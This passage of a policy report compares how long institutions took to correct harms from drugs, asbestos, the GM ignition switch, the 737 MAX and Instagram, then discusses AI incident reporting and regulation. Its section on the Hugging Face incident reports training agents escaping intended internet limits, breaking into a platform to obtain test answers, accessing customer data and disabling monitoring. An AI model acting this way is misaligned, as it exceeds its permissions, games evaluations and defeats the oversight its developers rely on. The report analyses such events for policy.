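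A reasonable estimate is that the number of consumer chatbot users now doubles every 20 months, but a particular use can grow much faster, as conversations about self-harm did in 2025. User numbers are a poor guide to cyberattacks and fraud. Institutions dealing with those harms should watch AI capabilities and releases, which can change what attackers can do within weeks.

The evidence suggests that AI takes years to spread in fields that require a licence, a safety case or a redesigned organisation, such as medical devices or driverless cars. However, much of that time passes before the public is exposed. Developers spent two decades on self-driving cars, but when Willison arrived at OpenAI's conference in San Francisco in October 2025, he saw more driverless Waymo taxis than ordinary cars outside. Regulators have years to prepare for such a technology, but once they approve it, its use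 may double as quickly as that of a consumer product.

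## How long correction took with earlier technologies

The comparison depends on loop time as well as growth. Medicine has the best records of loop time because regulators date every approval and doctors publish the bad reactions they see. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked up three dates for each medicine: the year it was launched, the year someone first reported the reaction that later led to its withdrawal, and the year a country first withdrew it.

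### Withdrawn medicines

The median time from a drug's launch to the first report was 8 years, from that report to the first withdrawal 6 years, and from launch to withdrawal 18 years. For drugs launched after 1960, these medians were 4, 3 and 10 years.

The medians for the two stages, 8 and 6 years, add up to 14 years rather than 18 because the medians of the parts do not add up to the median of the whole, as in the earlier example with four stages. The intervals were badly skewed, and a quarter of the drugs stayed on sale for 34 years or more. The 18-year or 10-year figure is therefore a better measure of the typical time from launch to withdrawal.

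These intervals only roughly match the four delays. The time from launch to first report includes the detection delay and any period before the drug hurt anyone. The time from report to withdrawal combines the attribution and decision delays, and nobody measured the compliance delay.

Harms were first reported sooner for newer drugs, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute to better monitoring and perhaps to larger numbers of patients. But drugs with an early first report took about as long to be withdrawn after that report as other drugs did, and this delay did not consistently shorten among drugs launched after 1960. This is probably because a report is weak evidence that the drug caused the harm. For 71% of the drugs, the best evidence behind the withdrawal was doctors' accounts of individual patients. If that is the reason, a better reporting system shortens the time to the first report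 but not the time spent arguing about whether the drug is the cause.

However, more than 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample. Some of this apparent speed-up may arise because the study covers withdrawals only up to 2013, so it misses slower withdrawals from recent decades. For example, a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if a country withdrew it within about eight years.

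Drugs have often stayed on sale for years after the first reported death. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, examined 95 drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew at least partly because patients had died. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 38 took more than two years. Only 26 of the 95 (27%) were withdrawn in every country that had sold them. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden let it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. Most of these delays are therefore for the first country to withdraw a drug, and other countries took longer or still have not withdrawn it.

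Drugs that killed at normal doses stayed on the market for an average of 4 years after the first reported death, while drugs that killed by overdose stayed for an average of 13. An overdose can always be blamed on the patient, and a regulator may reasonably think that a drug that is safe when taken properly should stay on sale. Only twelve drugs were in the overdose group, so the exact gap is unreliable, but almost every AI system raises the same question of whether to blame the product or its user.

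*How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) covered all 528 new drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009, including those that stayed on the market, so the share withdrawn can be calculated. By October 2013, 22 of the drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons, at a median of 1,271 days (about three and a half years) after approval. Half of the 22 had first received a serious safety warning, typically 907 days after approval and 329 days before withdrawal. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) received its warning in April 2002, was the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada in 2003, and left the market in September 2004.

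Weaker corrections, such as new warnings on a drug's label, come sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration grants some cancer drugs accelerated approval, which lets patients have them before trials have confirmed the benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examines the 52 new cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Nearly all 36 got new label warnings, and only two left the market for safety reasons. The agency acted on 12 of the 13 drugs for which it had made safety analysis part of the follow-up trials, and on 24 of the other 39. It may have asked for more analysis of drugs it already distrusted, but a simpler possible explanation is that looking for harm makes finding it more likely.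 These figures don't show whether the warnings reduced injuries.

### Asbestos, an ignition switch and an airliner

Asbestos, like most products, had neither the licensing agency nor the reporting system that medicines have. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) traces its history in Britain from 1898, when a factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned that the dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a London doctor told a government committee about a patient who had said he had outlived everyone else in his workroom, and who then died of scarred lungs. The first accepted finding came in 1930, when a government study reported the scarring disease, asbestosis, in two thirds of long-serving workers at one factory.

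Parliament had dust rules in force within about a year. They covered factories that made asbestos products, but not the far larger number of people who sawed asbestos boards, insulated pipes with asbestos or later removed it. The rules also addressed only one of the diseases asbestos causes. Richard Doll showed in 1955 that asbestos workers had a high risk of lung cancer, and by 1960 doctors in South Africa had linked the dust to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, even in people who had only lived near a mine. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999.

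Mesothelioma usually appears thirty years or more after a person breathes in asbestos fibres, so even a perfectly obeyed ban does nothing for people already exposed. British deaths from it stayed at about 2,500 a year between 2012 and 2020 and have started to fall only since then. The agency's book includes a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have meant about 34,000 fewer victims in the Netherlands. In 1965 the link with mesothelioma was plausible but not yet settled, so the figure is also an estimate of the harm caused by waiting for the link to be settled.

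General Motors (GM) had early signs of a faulty ignition switch, but nobody connected them. In 2002 an engineer approved the switch even though it turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine, disabling the power steering, brake assistance and airbags. Candice Anderson crashed her Saturn Ion in Texas in November 2004, and her fiancé was killed. She pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide, and a court didn't clear her until ten years after the crash.

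GM's engineers already knew that the cars stalled. According to a 2014 report GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas, they classed stalling as a matter of customer convenience because they did not realise that it also disabled the airbags. Other GM employees were studying crashes in which airbags had failed to open, but didn't know about the ignition switch. A Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to the airbag failures in a crash report in February 2007. GM and the federal road-safety agency both had copies. The agency considered an investigation that year and decided against it.

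An attempt to fix the fault delayed the answer further. In 2006 the engineer approved a stiffer switch but kept the old part number, so investigators who later compared older and newer cars could not understand why the newer ones performed better. In 2013 an expert working for the parents of a woman killed in 2010 took two switches apart and found the difference. Supplier documents confirmed it that October, and GM began the recall in February 2014. The recall covered 2.6 million cars, with repairs continuing into 2015, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

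The Boeing 737 MAX shows that the same country's institutions can act quickly, but also that a quick decision can be wrong. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a single faulty sensor led the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Within nine days the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had understood this and ordered airlines to remind pilots how to override the software. In December the agency's analysts estimated that, unless the software was fixed, the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

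The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, most other countries followed, and the FAA did so on 13 March. The grounding stopped the harm immediately, but it came 135 days after the first crash. The FAA had known about the sensor for nearly all of that time and had chosen a remedy that depended on pilots reacting correctly within seconds.

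### Social media

Instagram launched in October 2010 without needing any agency's approval and had a million registered users by December. It reached a billion monthly users in June 2018, so its user count doubled about every nine months for seven and a half years, close to ChatGPT's pace between 2023 and 2025.

Nobody can date the first harm from social media, but an early public signal came in 2017, when Britain's Royal Society for Public Health surveyed about 1,500 young people and they rated Instagram the worst of five platforms for their mental health. The survey measured opinions, and researchers continued to dispute whether social media causes depression or depressed teenagers use more of it. The official American response began later. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, lists a letter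 from 44 attorneys general in May 2021 opposing a planned Instagram for under-13s, a joint investigation from that November, and a federal lawsuit in October 2023. The states say the investigation found that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had internally documented harm to children's mental health and had failed to warn parents.

Two juries found against Meta one day apart in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta's platforms harm children and set a penalty of $375 million. In Los Angeles, jurors found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who had used the platforms compulsively since early childhood. They awarded her $6 million. Meta's share is 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Her lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling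 because US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. ABC News's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and Meta appealed in July. The company maintains that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

The states' own trial opened in Oakland on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement, which the judge quickly approved. Meta will pay the states between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. It must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and lock them out from midnight to six unless a parent agrees. It must also hide "like" counts from them and, within a year, be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart to a set standard of accuracy. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that an independent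 auditor will check its work, although the auditor's recommendations are not binding.

It is uncertain whether the settlement corrects the source of the harm. The sum is about three months of Meta's profit, according to Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*. Teenagers must also opt in to the feed without personalised recommendations, and few users ever change a default. Jackson also reports the opposite worry, that age checks will increase surveillance of everyone and that the states obtained by agreement terms that a court might have struck down as unconstitutional. The new limits apply only in the United States. In ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, compared the time limit to two hours of cigarettes a day. He was less critical of the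 age checks because they come with targets and independent tests.

The table compares the cases. Its first row gives medians, and each of the other rows covers a single case. Several of the starting dates are debatable.

| Case | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Compliance | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn drugs launched after 1960 | up to 4 years from launch | 3 years, together with decision | counted under attribution | not measured | 10 years from launch to first withdrawal |
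| Asbestos in Britain | unknown | 32 years, for asbestosis | 1 year to dust rules, 69 to a full ban | about 20 years after the ban | more than 120 years from first warning |
| GM ignition switch | under 1 year | 8 years | 4 months | a year or more | about 10 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX | same day | 9 days | 4 months to grounding | within a day | 4.5 months |
| Instagram and teenagers | up to 7 years from launch | 9 years to a verdict, still disputed | 5 months from verdict to settlement | too early to measure | 16 years from launch, unfinished |

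### What made correction fast

The danger from the 737 MAX was much easier to identify and stop than the danger from asbestos. The two crashes were sudden and public, investigators recovered recordings of what the aircraft did, and one piece of software had caused both. One company made the aircraft, and airlines may fly only what aviation authorities allow, so the authorities ended the danger by grounding it. Asbestos injuries appeared decades after exposure, and because smoking also causes lung cancer, the cause of a given case was harder to establish. Nobody licensed the material, and thousands of firms used it.

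We can't tell which advantage matters most, because there are so few cases and the advantages tend to occur together. GM is the most informative exception. One defect in one manufacturer's cars killed people in sudden crashes, and an agency could demand a recall, but correction still took ten years. It was slow because every crash had an ordinary explanation, such as speeding, drinking or not wearing a seat belt. Even when each injury is visible, an agency's power to stop a product does little good until somebody shows the agency the pattern across injuries.

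The drug studies give some independent support for the importance of a clear cause. Drugs were withdrawn about three times as fast after deaths at normal doses as after deaths by overdose, though much the same agencies handled both. The studies also suggest that regulators' authority matters, since countries with access to the same published reports acted decades apart or not at all. Onakpoya and colleagues found that withdrawals were rarer in Africa, where many countries have weak drug regulators. Regulators' orders also have to survive legal challenge. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phase-out of most asbestos products in 1989, but an appeals court threw out most of the order two years later.

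Correction can be faster when more than one authority is able to act. China's aviation regulator did not have to wait for the FAA to ground the 737 MAX, and once other countries had grounded it too, the FAA had to defend being an exception. Many authorities could also act on social media, but each had to build a case in court, and the first federal trial of the states' claims opened almost three years after they sued.

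The number of producers matters most when users can switch. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, and calls on TikTok and YouTube to accept the same limits. Meta gains if its competitors face the same restrictions, but the point is plausible, and the states accepted a version of it. Meta owes about $5 billion of the settlement only if its main rivals take on comparable obligations, in which case its daily limit also drops to one hour. A teenager who leaves Instagram may well find the same endless feed elsewhere, whereas a passenger whose 737 MAX is grounded may switch to an aircraft without the fault.

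### How far the cases apply to AI

Historical cases are a biased sample, and the biases pull in opposite directions. Studies of withdrawn drugs omit harmful drugs that are still on sale, so their medians make institutions look too fast. They also omit drugs that institutions corrected early, such as those that failed trials or got a safer dose in their first year, which makes institutions look slower. Lexchin's study helps with the second problem, because it starts from all approved drugs, but not with the first. He found 22 safety withdrawals among the 528 drugs, and that count doesn't show how many there should have been.

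Famous disasters are an even worse sample, since people remember them for the delay. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* chose its cases because warnings had been ignored. Its second volume, in 2013, tried to correct for this by examining 88 supposed false alarms, and judged that only four really were false alarms. That is some evidence that regulators err more often by waiting than by rushing, although an unnecessary ban prevents the use that might have shown the product was safe. Quick action can also be reversed. The makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales after patients died and later brought it back with safeguards, because the benefits still seemed to outweigh the risks.

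Unlike GM, a company that runs its AI model on its own servers can change the product for every user within hours, without sending parts to garages. That could remove most of the compliance delay, but it would have shortened GM's loop only from about ten years to nine, because it would not have reduced the eight years spent finding the cause. Software fixes can also be slow. The 737 MAX's fault was in its software too, and redesigning and testing the fix took so long that the FAA did not let the aircraft fly again until November 2020, twenty months after the grounding. The grounding protected passengers in the meantime, and an AI company could similarly switch off a faulty feature until it is repaired. Developers can neither switch off nor repair models that users have downloaded to their own machines.

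Frequent updates can also slow correction. When GM changed the switch but kept the part number, it prevented the comparison that would have exposed the fault. An AI company creates much the same problem when it alters a model without changing its name. A researcher trying to reproduce a dangerous answer from months earlier may be testing a different system and wrongly conclude that the complaint was mistaken. Companies could avoid this by dating each version and keeping copies of old models, at some cost.

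AI harms vary as much as these cases do. A driverless taxi hitting a pedestrian resembles the 737 MAX case, because there is a single operator, a recording and usually an authority that can take the cars off the road. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is more like the ignition switch case. The patient was already ill, and a doctor who sees her get worse has no particular reason to ask whether she consulted a chatbot. If people gradually become lonelier or less skilled because they rely on AI, the closest precedent is social media, where people still dispute the causes after the first verdicts. Chatbot companies hold records of what their products told each user, which is better evidence than asbestos inspectors or drug regulators ever had, but GM also held good evidence about its ignition switch and was still slow to correct it.

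If chatbot use keeps doubling every twenty months and harm per use stays the same, the earlier formula gives the growth in monthly harm over each of the historical loop times. Monthly harm would grow by 17% before a correction as fast as the grounding of the 737 MAX. It would reach 3.5 times its starting level after three years, the median time from first report to withdrawal for newer drugs. It would grow about ninefold in five years and three months, the time between the states' first letter and their settlement with Meta. Growth in chatbot use may well flatten before then, though use of Instagram doubled every nine months for longer than that.

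## Finding out that harm has happened

None of those corrections could begin until somebody recorded a harm. An airliner crash is obvious, but an AI system can harm people who don't know it was involved. Suppose employers screen job applications with a model that marks people down for gaps in their work history, and it wrongly rejects a thousand people who had been off sick. Each of them gets the same email as someone who lost out to better candidates, so they can't tell from it that the model rejected them wrongly.

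Before one of these rejections can serve as evidence, the applicant has to notice that something is wrong, suspect the software and report it. The recipient then has to group the report with similar ones, and someone has to see a pattern. If half of the thousand applicants feel unfairly treated, a fifth of those suspect software and a tenth of those complain, there will be ten reports. These shares are invented, but the real ones would multiply in the same way.

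The ten may also complain to different places, such as the employer, the software company, a discrimination agency and a newspaper. Scattered information is normal even in well-run systems. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of an emergency room in which staff reported most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers helped identify others. Wei and Heim add that some AI developers give the public no way to report a harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what happened.

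Related complaints are hard to group when one office files them under discrimination and another under software faults, much as GM classified stalling in its cars as a customer convenience problem. Even ten grouped complaints are hard to interpret without knowing whether the model rejected two thousand applicants or two million. Some complaints will also be mistaken, because people sometimes blame AI for a manager's decision.

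The software company has the records it needs to find the fault without any complaints, but it has to choose to compare how often its model rejects people with and without gaps in their work history.

### What the public databases collect

Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. Aviation and nuclear power kept systematic records of their failures, but he thought AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes. Members of the public submit reports of alleged incidents to the database, and editors decide which to publish. The OECD's monitor, launched in 2023, searches the web for news stories about AI incidents and classifies them.

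Both collections depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover, so they will probably include a death linked to a famous chatbot but not a thousand unexplained job rejections. A lawsuit or a well-known victim can also prompt reporters to look for similar cases, including old ones, so the count may rise in a month when the harm has not. As the searches for self-harm cases showed, the totals in either collection are a poor guide to how common a harm is.

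The databases are better at showing that a kind of harm exists than at showing how to prevent it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), their founder recalls that the Guardian relied on his team's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". But Wei and Heim find that such databases often lack the details needed to learn how to prevent similar cases. They also find that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, with little support from industry or government.

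No published study appears to have measured the usual time between an AI harm and the first report of it. The AI Incident Database dates both its incidents and the news stories about them, so researchers could estimate this lag, but their estimate would be too short. Suppose harms happen at a steady rate, and half are reported after one month and half after three years. A database that had been running for two years would contain only the harms reported after one month. Its average lag would be one month, when the true average is about a year and a half.

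### The Hugging Face incident

A single case with good dates can at least show which stages take the time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No one at OpenAI had told them to. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's complaint describes about 700 agents and an intrusion of roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

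The early dates in the table come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | OpenAI starts training an experimental model |
| 26 May | Agents first gain indirect access to the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage inside OpenAI, which then revokes compromised credentials and starts repairs |
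| July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report on it |
| 30 September | California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | The attorney general sues OpenAI |

OpenAI ran the systems where all this began, yet the agents had been getting online for more than five weeks before the outage. It learned partly by luck that it was responsible for the break-in. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face, which had noticed the attack first, had already cancelled them because somebody had used them in it.

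From then on the response was quick by the standards of the earlier cases. Disclosure came within three weeks of the break-in, and the subpoena and lawsuit followed 71 and 118 days after disclosure. But a lawsuit does not bind anyone until a judge rules or the parties settle, so the decision delay has not ended. OpenAI says it has meanwhile isolated its test environments better, restricted internet access and added monitoring. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that California had singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

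OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to *misaligned* strategies, meaning ones that conflict with their developer's intentions, to solve hard tasks. Engineers can strengthen a weak barrier, but if models will break rules to finish a task, the company also has to change how it trains them. Under the first explanation, an analyst looking for misbehaving models could have missed the case in a list of ordinary hacks.

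Hugging Face was better placed than most victims to notice harm, because it had technical staff and its own records, and the attack was sudden. The rejected job applicants have none of these advantages, so its case is a poor guide to how long their harm would go unnoticed.

### What the law requires companies to report

California already had a law on reporting AI incidents when the break-in happened, but it did not cover this one. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, the most powerful general-purpose systems. State officials said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

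The threshold is high. The triggers listed by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) include theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but these count only if somebody dies or is injured. The agents at Hugging Face injured nobody. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as a risk that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

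A high threshold keeps trivial reports from overwhelming a small office, but it also excludes near misses, which could warn of a danger before anyone dies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California was wrong to settle for this narrower law after the governor vetoed his first bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that even OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the incident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) then concluded in *Trust but Verify*, their report on carrying out the law, that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A lack of such information would be a serious gap in any reporting law, but it matters more for SB 53 because the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy.

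The table sets out the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Original start date 2 August 2026, but covers only high-risk systems | National regulators | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
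| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Unlike the American laws, Article 73 requires providers to report breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, which the EU Act counts as "serious incidents". The article covers only high-risk systems, but these include recruitment software. A provider that discovered its software had been unlawfully rejecting sick applicants would therefore have to report it, whereas SB 53 would not apply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which would delay the reporting duty in practice even if Article 73 kept its own date. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

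New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both developers and members of the public will be able to report incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what a report must contain, including the date, a plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Illinois has also passed a law that requires reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content since 2023, and South Korea has a reporting law.

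The United States has no federal duty to report incidents that covers general-purpose AI. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the bill's terms and thresholds. If Congress creates a reporting system at least as strict as California's, SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with the federal system instead, according to the text published by the legal database CounselStack.

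Nobody outside government can yet judge how well these laws work, because governments have not published figures on the reports they receive. California will start publishing anonymised yearly totals in 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025), but the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the individual reports from the state's public records law.

The 72-hour and 15-day reporting deadlines both run from when the company discovers the incident, so a company that never looks for a harm never triggers either one. OpenAI's agents were online for more than five weeks before the outage, and cutting twelve days from the reporting deadline would not have shortened that period.

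### Why companies avoid writing harms down

McGregor once expected companies and governments to build a shared collection of incidents with him. Eight years later they mostly have not, and he thinks the main reason is liability. To win compensation for an injury, a claimant has to show that she suffered harm. If an engineer writes a frank account of how a product hurt someone, a court can order the company to hand it over as evidence of that harm. The companies that understand their failures best therefore take the greatest legal risk by recording them.

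He points to the verdict against Meta and Google in March 2026, when plaintiffs in about two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. Many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which contain some of the same information but are not labeled as harms.

McGregor's claim rests on experience rather than measurements, but California's lawsuit supports it. Boone reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's publications against it, including its admission that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Lawyers at other AI companies will presumably have noticed. The penalties for failing to disclose are small compared with the $375 million penalty the New Mexico jury imposed on Meta. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives New York's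 maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer sooner, but it could also keep evidence from the courts and from people who have already been hurt. The states' case against Meta relied partly on the claim that the company had documented harm to children internally. If Meta's lawyers had kept such findings out of the record, its engineers might have learned just as much, but the states would have had a weaker case for forcing the company to act.

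### How aviation gets people to report

Aviation deals with this conflict by having one agency learn from mistakes and another punish them. Pilots and other aviation workers can report errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA regulates aviation but has NASA run the system, because NASA has no power over airlines. Wei and Heim call it the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting run by a body other than the regulator. NASA guarantees anonymity, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

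Wei and Heim's study covers nine industries, ranging from nuclear power to pesticides, and eight of them have reporting systems beyond independent databases. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability. Someone who fears a fine will not volunteer a mistake, but a regulator that promises never to punish cannot hold careless companies accountable. Wei and Heim therefore suggest a separate system for each purpose. They add that a regulator may not want to hear about failures that make it look bad, which is another reason for someone else to run the learning system.

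Aviation also collects the same information through several channels. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's records, which combine a central source with at least ten others. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI harms, because there is no independent count to compare the reports with.

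Copying NASA's system would solve only part of the problem for AI. The waiver protects pilots from FAA penalties but doesn't shield airlines from passengers' lawsuits, and McGregor thinks AI companies fear lawsuits. A confidential system might still encourage individual engineers to report problems, especially since SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. It would do less for the public, who don't report to NASA's system and are often the first to be harmed by a chatbot's mistakes.

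*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's CSET, found that relying on voluntary reporting alone failed in American healthcare, because it missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, and adding an independent board to investigate serious cases. McGregor proposes that governments start with security incidents, where they already have working arrangements and companies object less. A system limited to security incidents would probably have recorded the Hugging Face break-in, but it would have missed the harm to the job applicants.

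### Independent measurement

Every reporting system described so far depends on somebody deciding to report. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas call for a standardised system for tracking AI harms, with independent checks on the figures. They present it as an alternative to the argument in Washington about whether to slow AI development.

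The case against OpenAI shows why both parts of the proposal matter. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, anyone relying on the public figure would have missed about two thirds of the incidents. OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for counting differently, which is why companies need a standard definition. Without one, a company that monitors its agents carefully and reports every lapse will look more dangerous than a competitor that hardly checks.

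Measurement could become an excuse for delay, since there is always more to measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get, partly because companies choose what to disclose. A government may need to compel access to records before it knows how serious a harm is. This is a reason not to postpone every other rule until Esmer and Ozel's system is running, though it is not an objection to their proposal.

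Independent checks could also find harms that nobody reports. Suppose the hiring model in the earlier example had screened 100,000 applications and wrongly rejected 1,000 people. An auditor who reviewed 2,000 applications at random would expect to find about 20 wrongful rejections, enough to estimate the total at between 550 and 1,450. The complaints would have produced ten reports across several offices, with no way to estimate how many wrongful rejections went unreported. But the auditor would need access to the employers' records and a way to recognise a wrongful rejection, neither of which applicants can provide.

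## From warning to enforced rule: legislatures and regulators

An auditor can show that a hiring model wrongly rejected a thousand people, but only somebody with legal authority can make employers stop using it. A regulator may be able to enforce an existing law, such as a ban on discrimination. If that law is too general for employers to know what it requires, the regulator can write a detailed rule under it. If no law covers the problem, a legislature has to pass one, and regulators often need to write rules before they can enforce it.

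### How long each route takes

The European Union (EU) passes most of its laws at first reading. Between 2014 and 2019, those laws took about 18 months on average, according to the European Parliament. An average for the US Congress would mean little because most bills never become law.

In the United States, writing a rule under an existing statute often takes longer than passing a new statute. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average. In 2012 it reported that the workplace-safety agency had averaged more than seven years per standard over three decades, with the quickest taking 15 months and the slowest 19 years. The GAO blamed growing procedural requirements, changing priorities and the strict test that courts apply when reviewing these standards.

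Agencies with fewer checks can move faster. Chinese regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final version took effect that August. The rules were based on existing data and cybersecurity laws, and Chinese courts cannot strike down rules of this kind. The regulators did soften several requirements after a month of public comment.

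The time it takes to enforce existing law varies widely. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. OpenAI restored it on 28 April with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI had fixed the bug before the order, so the authority corrected the company's wider handling of personal data. The authority didn't finish its investigation until December 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million, which OpenAI contested.

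The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how slow the same route can be. From 2012 it used facial recognition that, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The company had stopped by the time Reuters exposed the practice in July 2020. In December 2023, the FTC banned it from using the technology for five years. By then the order could only deter Rite Aid from starting again and warn other shops.

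### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but Parliament did not settle which of its committees would lead the work until that December. When ChatGPT appeared, nineteen months after the proposal, neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had agreed its own version of the text. The later dispute over general-purpose models therefore explains only part of the delay, though it did make the final negotiations harder. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models in November 2023, and Verfassungsblog described industry lobbying to leave them out of the Act. Negotiators agreed to include them that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than 39 months after the proposal.

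The Act's duties were to start in stages so that companies and governments could prepare. For high-risk systems, preparation depended largely on technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers have kept up to date, records the delays in producing these standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still unfinished.

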